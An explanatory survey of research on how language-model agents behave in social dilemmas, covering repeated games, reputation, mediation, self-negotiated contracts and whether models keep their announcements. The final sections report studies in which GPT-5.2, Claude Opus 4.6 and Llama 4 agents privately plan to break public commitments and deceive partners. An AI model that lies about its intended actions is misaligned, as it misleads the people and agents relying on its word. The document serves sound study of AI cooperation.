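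The comparison with people is loose. The study had no human participants and took its benchmark from earlier experiments, in which people played against other people who reacted to them. A random partner's next move doesn't depend on whether the model forgives or retaliates, so the model would score highest on average by defecting in every round. Forgiving such a partner gives it points at the model's expense and can't restore cooperation.

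The same is true of the program that defected once against GPT-4, since it would have gone on cooperating whatever GPT-4 did. Neither study tests the case that matters most to a shop and a wholesaler, where forgiving restores a profitable arrangement and refusing to forgive destroys it. Both do show that models of the same period had very different default responses to a defection. Tit-for-tat succeeds because it doesn't defect first, retaliates when provoked and forgives afterwards, and none of the three models in *Nicer Than Humans* combined these traits.

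### Adapting when the partner changes

Models did better in a tournament against responsive partners. *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models* tested them against 240 classical strategies, in games that either lasted 50 rounds or had a 5% chance of ending after each round. The models performed as well as or better than tit-for-tat and the other leading strategies. They tended to cooperate first, retaliate when provoked and show some generosity.

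The study also changed the partner's strategy partway through a game, but its accounts of the results conflict. According to the introduction, models adapt more slowly than people. According to the abstract, they match or surpass human adaptability, and in the table of results the best model recovers in 3.7 rounds on average, against 5.4 for people. Only ten people took part. The measure, the number of rounds until a player "recovers" after the switch, is also doubtful, because returning quickly to cooperation is a mistake if the partner has changed from cooperating to defecting. The study therefore can't establish whether models or people adapt better.

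*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) reports a cleaner test, in which six models played Rock-Paper-Scissors against two predictable programs. After a win, the first program usually repeated its move, while the second usually switched to the move that its last one beats, such as from rock to scissors. On average, people finished about 2 wins ahead of the first program and about 6 ahead of the second. The models finished 4.5 wins ahead of the first but 6.4 behind the second.

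Their habits explain the difference. After losing, the models mostly switched to the move that their own last move would have beaten. For example, a model that lost to paper with rock would then play scissors, which wins if the program repeats paper but loses if it switches to rock. The models did this against both programs, and it happened to work against one but not the other, whereas people adapted to each opponent. Models built to reason at length did no better on the whole, and one of them, DeepSeek-R1, finished 20 wins behind the second program. These models date from 2024 and early 2025, but the test shows why a good score against one partner isn't evidence that a model has understood that partner.

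### Newer models

In the largest recent comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models from seven developers in 38 games. The models were similar at coordinating and at strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. People cooperate about 37% of the time in single-round experiments.

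Behaviour in the last round differed just as much. In ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 almost always cooperated in round 1 and still did so 57% of the time in round 10, when the other player can no longer punish defection. Human cooperation usually falls to 10–20% by then. Gemini 3 Pro started at 87%, stayed above 54% through round 9 and then dropped to zero. A supplier dealing with an agent like this could rely on it for most of a fixed contract but would need to collect the last payment in advance. GPT-5 Nano rarely cooperated in any round.

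Affonso suggests that the Claude models treat cooperation as valuable in itself, and notes that their written reasoning mentions fairness even in round 10. He also acknowledges that they may not be inclined to apply the logic of a known last round. The two explanations have the same consequence for a partner until someone changes the agent's instructions, after which the consequences may differ.

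Models from different developers also differ in how readily they forgive. In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, GPT-5.2 rarely defected first, and tit-for-tat best described its play, but it punished defections for longer than people did. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) found that Claude 3 Haiku was the most forgiving of three models and would return to cooperating even after its partner had exploited it.

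A model's developer also doesn't reliably predict how often the model cooperates. Among OpenAI's smaller models, the cooperation rate fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 6.3% for GPT-5 Mini, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8.3% to 56.8% over successive versions.

### The chance of another round

A player who cooperates for strategic reasons should do so more often when the continuation probability δ is high. People do, but several studies have found that δ has little or no effect on models. Akata and colleagues found that GPT-4 did not adjust to it, and Anwar and Georgalos describe an experiment by Kasberger and colleagues in which pairs of GPT-3.5 agents cooperated at high rates almost regardless of δ. Tewolde and colleagues also found little or no effect in newer models playing the Prisoner's Dilemma with δ at 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9.

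That last result is weaker evidence than it looks. The threshold for δ derived in the previous section is 0.5 for the payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues used. All three values of δ they tested are above it, so a fully strategic player could cooperate at all of them. A better test would include values on both sides of the threshold.

Zheng and colleagues provide one. With their payoffs of 100, 65, 35 and 10, the threshold is 35/65, or about 0.54. They compared six models with people from an earlier experiment, and the percentages are rates of cooperation:

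| Description of the game | People | Six models |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one round | 10.3% | 16.2% |
| δ = 0 | 9.2% | 33.3% |
| δ = 0.5 | 27.4% | 38.4% |
| δ = 0.75 | 37.6% | 37.8% |

People cooperated more as δ rose past the threshold, but the models did not. The first two rows describe the same game, since a game with no chance of a second round is a one-round game. People treated the two descriptions alike, but the models cooperated twice as often when the prompt stated a zero chance of continuing as when it described a single round. Much of that gap comes from Claude 3.5, which cooperated 37.5% of the time under the one-round description and 100% of the time under the other. DeepSeek-R1 almost never cooperated at any δ, so a nearly constant average can hide large differences between models.

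Having a lasting partner may also affect cooperation less in some models than in people. Gao and Raffo (2026), in *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models*, compared five small open models with published data on people. The people cooperated in 56.1% of rounds with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. Qwen 2.5 cooperated in every round of both conditions, and Phi Mini cooperated more with changing partners. The study is modest, and the changing partners had no memory, so the conditions differed in more than the length of the relationship.

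Payne and Alloui-Cros found evidence on the other side. They told their models the chance that a game would end after each move, and set it at 10%, 25% or 75% in different tournaments. The models often mentioned this chance in their explanations. Google's Gemini models in particular changed their play with the conditions, while OpenAI's stayed cooperative even when this greatly lowered their scores. But the researchers ran each tournament only once, and an explanation that mentions the future can still rest on a poor reading of the partner. In one game, a Gemini model justified defecting by citing the 25% chance that the game would end and its partner's two defections in three moves. That partner was playing generous tit-for-tat, which occasionally lets a defection go unpunished, so Gemini must have defected in both of the first two rounds and then treated the replies as signs of a hostile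 partner.

Newer models behave differently when a game has future rounds. Tewolde and colleagues found that they almost always defected in a single round and cooperated far more when the game was repeated, and Gemini 3 Pro reacted sharply when it knew which round was the last. But the studies mostly do not find that models respond to how likely another round is.

If a model's cooperation rate stays the same when the incentive changes, the cooperation probably comes from a default that training produced or from the wording of the prompt, even though a high rate can look like a sensible response to incentives. Such a default could make the agent a steadier partner than a calculating one, for instance in the weeks before the shop's lease runs out. But the wholesaler would then have little influence over the agent. Promising a longer contract wouldn't make an uncooperative agent cooperate, and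 threatening to leave might not deter a dishonest one.

### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between models. GPT-4 and Llama 3 did not forgive a partner's defection, while Llama 2 often did. Cooperation can also differ several-fold between two model versions from the same developer.

Whether models cooperate also depends heavily on the prompt. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, had Gemini Pro agents bid for shares of a resource. Agents told to maximise the current round's profit settled on bids of 0.5 and earned 0.5 each. If both had bid 0.1, they would have kept the same shares and earned 0.9 each. Agents reached outcomes like this when the prompt explained that lower bids would benefit everyone, suggested a low bid as a signal, and recommended punishing anyone who took advantage. Yao and colleagues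 conclude that LLM agents tend to cooperate when given the opportunity, but this prompt also gave them most of the strategy.

The same moves can have opposite interpretations depending on what a model knows about the game's length. The models in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten, through round 15. If they had known that the game could last at most 15 rounds, theory would have predicted constant defection. An early version of the paper described this limit as known to the models, but the prompts did not include it. Without that information, steady cooperation can be rational.

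Payoffs also differ between studies. The threshold for δ is 0.4 with Akata and colleagues' payoffs and 0.54 with those of Zheng and colleagues, so cooperation is easier to justify in the first game. Multiplying every payoff by ten leaves the threshold unchanged, yet *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) reports that scaling the payoffs changes how models play. An agent that handles $20 invoices honestly might therefore act differently with $20,000 ones, even if the temptation grows only in proportion.

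The amount of history in the prompt can change how a model responds to a partner who always defects. In *Nicer Than Humans*, Llama 2 learned to defect against such a partner and kept defecting when the prompt contained only the last ten rounds. When the prompt contained the whole game, Llama 2 defected after five to ten rounds, then gradually went back to cooperating, and was cooperating fully by round 50. A ten-round study would have missed this return to cooperation, and researchers might have concluded that Llama 2 protects itself well. Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 showed no such effect of history length.

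### What a famous game can show

The Prisoner's Dilemma is among the most discussed games in the social sciences, so models' training text contains a lot about it, including advice to play tit-for-tat and to defect in the last round. Tewolde and colleagues found that, of four dilemmas, models did best in this one, and suspect the reason is its simplicity or its frequency in training text. Neutral labels such as F and J remove the familiar words, but models can still recognize the game from its payoffs.

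Payne and Alloui-Cros reply that memory is of limited use in their tournaments. The length of each game was uncertain, some partners were random, and others were language models, whose play is little covered in the literature. They also found that each developer's models had a distinctive style, which wouldn't happen if all were copying one textbook answer. This is good evidence against simple copying but weaker evidence of understanding. A model could also have read that cooperation is less worthwhile when a game is likely to end soon, and could repeat this in its explanation whether or not it affected the choice.

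A model that plays tit-for-tat in such a game may be recalling the strategy, so failures are more informative than successes. For example, a model has failed despite all it has read if it cooperates more when the prompt calls the chance of another round "zero" than when it says there is one round. Comparisons that change one feature at a time are more reliable than overall rates, because the model is equally familiar with the game in both conditions. The wholesaler could make such a comparison by testing the shop's agent on ordinary invoices, with its real instructions, and changing only whether a short delivery is followed by an apology and the missing cans.

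## Group dilemmas: reasoning, reputation and enforceable agreements

Suppose the shop shares a cold store with three neighbours, and each shop's agent decides every month whether to pay towards its upkeep. This is a public goods game. Each shop saves money by free-riding (using the store without paying), but the store closes if all four do so. Cooperation is harder to maintain than with a single wholesaler, because an agent that punishes one free-rider by withholding payment also hurts the neighbours who paid.

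In 2025, two studies reported that models cooperate less in such games when they reason before answering.

### The 2025 finding on reasoning

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had OpenAI's GPT-4o play a single round of the four-player public goods game from the first section, except that each player had 100 points and had to contribute all or none of them to the common project. When GPT-4o answered directly, it contributed in 96 of 100 trials. They then had it write out a set number of reasoning steps before answering (chain-of-thought prompting). With five or six steps, cooperation fell by about 60%, and with 15 steps the model contributed 33% of the time. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again had a similar effect.

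A model that works through the payoffs will probably find that it earns more by keeping its points. GPT-4o also wrote its own lists of steps, and one ended with ensuring the model's self-interest, although the prompt gave it no goal.

Li and Shirado also compared ready-made models from four developers by counting how often each model contributed in 100 trials of the same game.

| Without reasoning | Contributed | With reasoning | Contributed |
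|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96 | o1 | 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100 | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23 | DeepSeek-R1 | 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, extended thinking | 93 |

The reasoning version contributed less in every pair, but DeepSeek-V3 mostly kept its points even without reasoning, and Claude barely changed. Only the Claude pair compared the same model with reasoning switched on and off. The other pairs may differ in training as well as in reasoning.

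In a further experiment, groups of four models played ten rounds, learning the result of each round but not how many would follow. All-GPT-4o groups gained 3,932 points on average, and all-o1 groups gained 740. These figures seem to be the whole group's gain over keeping all its points, which can be at most 4,000. In groups with two of each model, GPT-4o initially contributed 95% of the time and o1 20%, and the group's overall contribution rate settled below 50%. The o1 players earned more than the GPT-4o players in their own group, but a group's total earnings fell as its number of o1 players rose.

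In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) gave models a way to enforce cooperation. Seven agents played 15 rounds, each choosing one of two groups at the start of every round. Both groups played a public goods game in which each member had 20 tokens and a shared project multiplied contributions by 1.6. In one group, members could then reward or punish each other. Each token spent on a reward gave the recipient 1 token, and each token spent on punishment took away 3.

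Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment the study was modelled on. GPT-4o contributed 13.7, and the reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, giving 5 tokens or fewer in 69% of cases. To enforce cooperation, every model rewarded more often than it punished, whereas people punished 1.66 times for every reward.

The results for OpenAI's o3-mini fit the headline finding poorly. Its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Its earnings fell from 43.7 to 41.5 to 37.0 tokens per round, while the ratio of punishments to rewards rose. At the high setting, the agents earned less than the 40 tokens each would have had if nobody had contributed or punished anyone. The high setting had only one run, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that the amount of reasoning alone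 doesn't determine how much a model contributes.

### Four arrangements that support cooperation

The 2025 studies examined how models behave under a given set of rules. In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues compared rule changes that should let even selfish agents cooperate. They tested six set-ups: Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning. They gave the actions neutral labels in the prompts and told every model to maximise its own total points. Every combination of set-ups played three times, making more than 50,000 decisions in total.

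They played four social dilemmas:

- a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which mutual cooperation pays 2 points each and mutual defection 1 each, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator nothing;
- a public goods game with three players, in which the project multiplies contributions by 1.5;
- the Traveller's Dilemma, in which two sellers each name a price from $2 to $5. If they match, both earn that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earns the lower price plus $2, and the other earns the lower price minus $2. Undercutting a $5 rival by a dollar therefore pays $6, and the same reasoning drives both down to $2;
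- a trust game in which both players choose at the same time. Each earns 10 if the trustor invests and the trustee shares, and 4 if neither does. If the trustor invests and the trustee keeps everything, the trustee gets 20 and the trustor nothing.

In the simplest arrangement, repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, and each model receives a record of the last three rounds before it chooses.

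Under the reputation mechanism, each model plays a randomly chosen partner every round and sees that partner's recent record. The simple version of the record covers only the partner's own games, while the extended version also includes earlier games played by the partner's opponents.

Mediation adds a third party that can act for the players. Each player proposes a mediator, which is a rule that decides the move for everyone who hands over their choice, based on how many do. The players vote for every proposal they find acceptable, and the one with the most votes wins. Each player then decides whether to hand over its choice or act alone. A good rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma is to cooperate if both players hand over and to defect for the one who hands over if only one does. If the wholesaler hands over, the shop earns 2 by doing the same and at most 1 by acting alone. If the wholesaler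 acts alone, the shop loses nothing by handing over, because the mediator defects for it.

Contracts attach payments to actions. The players propose contracts and vote on them in the same way, and the winning contract takes effect only if everyone signs. Suppose the contract makes a defector pay the other player 2 points. Cooperating is then the better choice whatever the other player does. If the other player cooperates, cooperating earns 2 points, while defecting earns 1 instead of 3. If the other player defects, cooperating earns 2 points instead of 0, while defecting earns 1.

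### Equal in theory

Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers all four arrangements. If another combination of actions would be better for everyone than an equilibrium of the single-round game, the players can earn the payoffs of that better outcome under each arrangement, with strategies that none of them would gain by abandoning at any point. For repetition and reputation, another round must also be likely enough, as in the folk theorem. The proof uses versions of grim trigger in which players also return to the single-round equilibrium if they fail to adopt the right mediator or contract.

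The full result for reputation holds only in the extended version with complete records. If an agent defected last week, its next partner needs to know whether it cheated an honest player or punished a cheat, and the agent's own record doesn't show this. In the simple version, cooperation can still be an equilibrium, but it may depend on threats that players would not want to carry out. The same weaker guarantee applies when models see only a few recent rounds, as they did in the experiments.

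Mutual defection also remains stable under all four arrangements, as in ordinary repeated games, if every player expects the others to defect and refuse any contract. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether a group of models finds the better outcome.

### Unequal in practice

The table shows how much of the possible gain from cooperation the models achieved. The figure is 0% if everyone defects and 100% if everyone cooperates. The single-game columns are calculated from the average payoffs that Tewolde and colleagues report.

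| Arrangement | Prisoner's Dilemma | Public goods | Traveller's Dilemma | Trust game | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 3% | 6% | 9% | 7% |
| Repetition | 77% | 33% | 36% | 89% | 59% |
| Reputation, simple | 41% | 17% | 4% | 67% | 32% |
| Reputation, extended | 36% | 10% | 2% | 43% | 23% |
| Mediation | 83% | 47% | 67% | 81% | 70% |
| Contracts | 84% | 88% | 71% | 78% | 80% |

Contracts have the highest average, but much of their lead comes from the public goods game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma they do only slightly better than repetition, and in the trust game they do worse. This suggests that a shop and its regular wholesaler may not need much more than the prospect of future deliveries, whereas the four shops with the cold store would gain a lot from a binding agreement. With three or more players, a contract can penalise only the free-rider, whereas a player who responds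 by withholding contributions also hurts the others.

Mediation did worse than contracts, mostly because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often didn't let even a well-designed mediator choose for them. One good contract proposal was usually enough for the whole group, so most models didn't need to design one themselves.

A contract can still be a bad deal for one of its signatories. In the public goods game, Claude averaged about 0.85 points under contracts, less than the 1 point each player gets when nobody contributes, though its results varied widely between runs. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice in these games. The benchmark enforces every contract perfectly and at no cost. A real shop would need a court, a trading platform or an escrow service to enforce its contracts, and the fees and delays would reduce its gain.

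### What happens when operators switch models

The averages above weight all six set-ups equally, but businesses would tend to drop models that earn little. Tewolde and colleagues estimated the effect with replicator dynamics, a calculation from evolutionary game theory. It starts with equal shares of each set-up. At each of 1,000 steps, it works out what each set-up earns against the current mix and increases the shares of the more successful ones.

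The share of the possible gain rose from 59% to 99% under repetition and reached practically 100% under mediation and contracts. It fell from 7% to 2% without any arrangement. The calculation does not cover reputation, where a model's earnings depend on a changing series of partners rather than a single match-up.

Selection can favor cooperators in a repeated game and remove them in a one-round game. Suppose that some agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma play grim trigger and the others always defect, with an 80% chance of another round after each one. Two grim-trigger agents earn 2 points each per round. When a grim-trigger agent meets a defector, it gets 0 in the first round and 1 in each later round, an average of 0.8 when each round is weighted by its chance of taking place. The defector averages 1.4 in that game, and two defectors earn 1 each per round. If half the agents use each strategy,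 grim trigger averages 1.4 and constant defection 1.2, so grim trigger spreads. Its lead grows as it spreads, because more of its games are with other grim-trigger agents. In a one-round game, a defector always earns 1 point more than a cooperator in the same population, so selection removes the cooperators.

The result also depends on the starting mix, since grim trigger dies out in this example if fewer than a quarter of the agents play it at the start. The calculation changes which models are in use but not how each one plays. The 99% figure therefore applies to a market whose operators have already dropped the poor performers, while a wholesaler who faces a mix of old and new agents today should expect something closer to 59%.

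### Is reasoning to blame?

CoopEval complicates the 2025 finding, because the newer models almost always defected in single rounds, even Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning. Only GPT-4o, the oldest model, still cooperated in about half of its choices, and it free-rode about 80% of the time in the public goods game. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that developers now train even their non-reasoning models on text that contains worked-out reasoning. The evidence for this is limited, because Gemini is the only clear case of a model that defected without first writing out its reasoning. All the other set-ups, including the non-reasoning Qwen3-30B, wrote out theirs before choosing.

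The instructions also differed. Defection is the correct answer for a model told to maximise its own points in a single round. The 2025 studies set no goal, so they come closer to measuring a model's natural disposition. CoopEval measures strategic competence under a selfish goal, meaning whether a model can recognise when cooperating would earn it more points. A wholesaler could rely on a competent agent under a well-made contract, but would learn little from its CoopEval score about how it behaves when its instructions leave the goal open.

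Some of the older models' cooperation may also have had little to do with the payoffs. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, tested three older non-reasoning models and three newer reasoning models in 20-round games against scripted partners. In one of these, a "harmony game", a player earns more by cooperating whatever the partner does. The newer models cooperated every time, while the older models cooperated only about 60% of the time and often mentioned matching the partner in their explanations.

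In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the newer models cooperated in 91% of rounds with a generous partner and 18% with an exploitative one. Their overall cooperation rates ranged from 52% to 57%, no lower than the older models' 43% to 57%. De Melo and colleagues acknowledge that the two generations differ in training and size as well as reasoning, so the comparison can't show which of these caused the difference.

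Reasoning models also differ from each other. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), agents did best by always sharing information, yet 39.3% of the private reasoning notes of OpenAI's o3 contained clear arguments for defecting, compared with 0.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The evidence suggests that reasoning often makes models respond more to incentives, which lowers cooperation when defecting benefits them. But a reasoning model can also withhold help when it has nothing to gain by doing so, as o3 did.

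### Why reputation did worse than repetition

A partner's reputation affects how much models cooperate. In the experiment by de Melo and colleagues, the newer models cooperated in 62% of rounds with partners described as cooperative and 42% with those described as competitive. Yet in CoopEval, models cooperated much less when given records of past play than when they played repeatedly with one partner.

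One reason is that retaliation spreads. In CoopEval's reputation games, models defected 80–100% of the time against a partner who had defected in its last round. If an honest agent defects in response to a cheat, its record then contains a defection, so its next partner will probably defect too, which damages that partner's record in turn. Two agents that play only each other can at least resolve the conflict between themselves.

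The extended records should have prevented this by showing who provoked whom, but models cooperated less with them than with the simple ones. Each extended record was a nested list of the partner's games, the games of the partner's past partners, and so on, which the models may have failed to interpret. Longer histories can also reduce cooperation in other settings. In one dilemma in *The Memory Curse* (2026), GPT-OSS-20B cooperated 99% of the time when it saw one past round and 25% when it saw 80, though Gemma 3 12B cooperated fully at every length.

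Surprisingly, models also cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the last round than with newcomers who had no record. An agent that can expect no reward for a good record has little reason to keep one. Outside the Gemini models, between half and all of the first choices in the public goods game and the Traveller's Dilemma were uncooperative.

Finally, when models had reputations, they did worse if another round was more likely, even though a good reputation should then be more valuable. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with simple records, they achieved 54% of the possible gain when the chance of another round was 70%, but only 32% when it was 90%. This is hard to explain as strategic play and suggests that the models did not account for the value of their reputation.

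For agents that meet many strangers, a public log of past actions is therefore a weak basis for trust. If the wholesaler sees that a new customer's agent disputed three invoices last month, it can't tell whether the agent was cheating or had received three short deliveries. Until it can, it has good reason to ask for a deposit or prepayment, and so does a customer's agent dealing with an unknown wholesaler.

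### Gossip instead of records

Written judgements can add the missing context. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a donation game in which one agent can give up an amount *c* so that another gains a larger amount *b*. Agents alternate between donor and recipient, and no pair meets twice, so the recipient can never repay the donor. After each decision, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism.

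Suppose that agents help only those with a good reputation, and that an agent values a point in the next round at γ times a point now. An agent that donates loses *c* points now and receives *b* points in the next round, when it is its turn to receive. An agent that refuses loses nothing now but gets no help later. Donating is therefore worthwhile if γ*b* ≥ *c*, or γ ≥ *c*/*b*. Without messages, no other agent learns of a refusal, so a selfish agent should never donate.

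The agents were instructed to maximise their own long-term gains. Without gossip, all four reasoning models never donated, while GPT-4o Mini donated 36% of the time for no return. With gossip, o4-mini donated 98% of the time and Kimi K2 73%. DeepSeek-V3.1 offers the most useful comparison because it can run with reasoning on or off. Without gossip, it never donated in either mode. With gossip, it donated 94% of the time without reasoning and 100% with it, so reasoning did not make this model less cooperative when cooperation was in its interest.

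Reasoning models also donated more when γ was higher, unlike most models in the earlier two-player studies, and they mostly refused to donate when the game had a known last round. Some chat models kept donating even then, which is kinder to partners but less consistent with their instructions.

When Zhu and colleagues replaced the messages with a bare 0 or 1 without saying which was good, cooperation dropped sharply. Even after the researchers explained the code, several models did worse than they had with full messages. Most models could cope with some lying. Two attackers who always defected, praised each other and slandered everyone else usually earned less than the honest agents, who compared the messages with their own experience.

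These results may be optimistic for a real market, since each population seems to have consisted of copies of one model, which are likely to write and judge alike. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) describes work by Hilbe and colleagues showing that several well-known reputation rules become unstable once observers have different and partly mistaken information. Agents from different developers may similarly disagree about what counts as a fair dispute.

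### Contracts that agents write themselves

The contracts in CoopEval were short lists of payments. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) let agents negotiate more realistic ones. Two agents crossed a board of red and blue squares, and each move used up a chip of the square's colour. One agent held almost only red chips and the other almost only blue, so they often needed each other's help. They could make non-binding promises to supply the chips for each other's later moves, and they broke about a third of them.

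The researchers then let the agents agree on a contract before they moved. In one version, a separate model turned the agreed terms into a form that a program could carry out. This raised the agents' joint score from 77% to 89% of the maximum. When only one agent needed help to finish, that agent earned 68% more with such a contract, and the stronger agent did about as well as before.

In another version, the contract stayed in ordinary language, and a judge model read the negotiation at every turn to decide whether the contract covered the next move. On boards where neither agent could finish alone, both agents finished in 61% of games without a contract, 79% with the automatic contract and 46% with the ordinary-language contract.

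The agreed terms were about equally generous in both versions. Each agent needed the other to cover two squares, but the contracts covered only about 1.3 on average, so the agents usually had to arrange further help. With ordinary-language contracts they made fewer than half as many offers to trade for that help, and when they turned down a trade they nearly always cited the contract. Wyse and colleagues tested only six models, each against a copy of itself and mostly with one game per board. None was among the strongest available in 2026. Still, a shop could have the same problem if its contract guarantees only two thirds of the weekly order and its agent treats the rest as settled.

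## Promises: whether models do what they announce

Few dealings between the shop and the wholesaler will be covered by an enforceable contract. The shop's agent writes that it will pay on Friday, and the wholesaler relies on that message and ships on Thursday. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk because they cost nothing to send and bind nobody.

Cheap talk can be believable when the sender has no reason to mislead. If the agent writes that someone will be in on Tuesday to take a delivery, the wholesaler can believe it, because a wasted trip helps neither side. The wholesaler can't trust "We will pay in full" in the same way, because an agent that plans to withhold payment wants the goods as much as an honest one does and would send the same message.

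### Plan, announcement and action

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, tested whether models do what they announce. Five agents play ten rounds of a game, and each round has three stages. First, each agent privately writes down the action it intends to take, what it will say in public, and how it will react to the others. Then the agents announce their actions in turn, each seeing the earlier announcements. Finally, each agent reads all the announcements and privately chooses its real action.

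After seeing the results, each agent rates its trust in every other agent from 1 ("will definitely defect/lie") to 5 ("reliably follows through") and adds a short comment. These ratings and comments go into its planning prompt for the next round.

In one of the six games, the Diner's Dilemma, five diners split a restaurant bill equally. The expensive dish is worth $10 to whoever eats it and costs $8, and the cheap dish is worth $5 and costs $2. Each diner comes out $3 ahead if everyone orders the cheap dish and $2 ahead if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gets $5 more in value and pays only a fifth of the extra $6, so the switch gains that diner $3.80 whatever the others order and costs each of them $1.20.

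Suppose agent J privately plans to announce the cheap dish and order the expensive one. All five agents announce the cheap dish, and the other four keep their word. The bill comes to $16, or $3.20 each, so J ends up with $6.80 and the others with $1.80 each. The others might then lower J's trust score from 3 to 1, and they will see that score when they plan the next round.

J has broken a commitment, which in this study means not doing what one announced. Shi and colleagues call the deviation premeditated because J's private plan already contained it. If J had planned and announced the cheap dish, then switched after hearing the others, they would call the deviation impulsive. That word can be unfair, because an agent that offers to do a job and then hears two others offer has a good reason to change its mind.

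### Rates that depend on the game

The study covers GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. Each of its 126 combinations of game, models and speaking order was played 20 times, giving about 126,000 observations of one agent in one round. For groups of five copies of one model, the table shows the share of announcements that the agents broke and, in brackets, how many of those breaks were premeditated.

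| Game | Main feature | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | Splitting the bill rewards expensive orders | 96.7% (100%) | 26.7% (98%) | 98.4% (100%) |
| El Farol Bar | Going out pays only if fewer than half go | 49.3% (32%) | 36.6% (74%) | 98.6% (100%) |
| Tragedy of the Commons | A lake collapses if the total catch is too high | 74.2% (54%) | 53.8% (89%) | 10.2% (28%) |
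| Volunteer's Dilemma | Everyone loses $5 unless someone volunteers | 29.2% (4%) | 61.9% (44%) | 65.7% (87%) |
| Public goods | A shared pot rewards free-riding | 25.5% (92%) | 19.8% (92%) | 87.6% (95%) |
| Weakest Link | The lowest effort sets everyone's reward | 15.3% (76%) | 0.0% | 25.0% (75%) |

No model is equally honest in every game. GPT-5.2 ranges from 15.3% to 96.7%, Claude from 0% to 61.9% and Llama from 10.2% to 98.6%, so a model's record in one game is a poor guide to its behavior in another. Agents planned about four fifths of all broken promises in advance, but GPT-5.2 planned very few of its own in the Volunteer's Dilemma.

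Incentives explain part of the variation. In the Weakest Link, each agent receives $3 per unit of the lowest effort in the group and pays $2 per unit of its own. An agent that plans an effort of 2 gains nothing by making the others believe it will choose 5, so it has no reason to lie. All the Claude agents announced and chose the maximum effort in every round. In the Diner's Dilemma, every agent gains when the others order the cheap dish, so an agent might announce the cheap dish even if it plans to order the expensive one. But incentives can't explain all of the variation, because GPT-5.2 broke its announcements seven times as often as Llama in the Tragedy of the Commons under identical rules.

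### Changes over ten rounds

Shi and colleagues describe four patterns in how often models broke their announcements over time. Some rates stayed high throughout, such as GPT-5.2's in the Diner's Dilemma, which never fell below 90%. Others fell quickly. Claude broke every announcement in the first round of the Diner's Dilemma but only 6% in the second, then between 12% and 28% in later rounds. Other rates fell gradually, including Llama's in the Weakest Link, which went from 72% to 10%. Only GPT-5.2's rate in the Volunteer's Dilemma rose, from 10% in the first round to between 31% and 38% from the fourth round on.

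Claude's agents quickly became more honest but no more cooperative. They kept ordering the expensive dish and earning $2 each, but now they usually said beforehand that they would order it.

In the public goods game, two models became more honest in different ways. Each agent has five tokens, and the pot multiplies contributions by 1.5, so average earnings are 5 plus half the average contribution. GPT-5.2 and Claude both broke nearly all their announcements in the first round and under a tenth in the last. By then GPT-5.2 was earning 5.03, which means that it was contributing almost nothing and usually saying so in advance. Claude was earning 6.07, which implies an average contribution of about two tokens. Someone who tracked only whether these agents kept their word would rate them about equally.

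The prompts also gave the models little reason to protect a reputation. The models were told to maximise their payout but not that more rounds would follow, although the request for trust scores hinted at this.

### Broken announcements that harm nobody

GPT-5.2 and Llama agents both broke nearly all their announcements in the Diner's Dilemma. The GPT-5.2 agents nearly always announced the cheap dish but ordered the expensive one every time, and earned $2 each. The Llama agents announced the expensive dish but ordered the cheap one, and earned $2.99 each, almost the most that a group can earn together.

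The Llama agents nevertheless gave each other an average trust score of 1.07 out of 5, slightly below the 1.17 among the GPT-5.2 agents. The scores reflected whether partners had kept their word, but not how well these partners were treating each other. This is reasonable given how the prompt defines the scale, but it makes the scores a poor guide to choosing partners. A partner who knew either model's habits could have predicted its order almost perfectly without the announcement.

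### Mixed groups

Shi and colleagues also placed one or two agents of one model in a group of agents of another model. In the Diner's Dilemma, a lone Llama that announced first in a group with four GPT-5.2 agents earned $0.82 a round, while they earned $2.37. With four Claude agents, it earned $0.02 and they earned $2.62. The gaps appeared in the first round and lasted for all ten. Llama did even worse when it announced last.

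If four agents always order the expensive dish and the fifth orders the cheap one, the fifth ends up with −$1.80 and the others with $3.20 each. Llama's average earnings match what it would get by ordering the cheap dish in about half the rounds with Claude and a third of the rounds with GPT-5.2.

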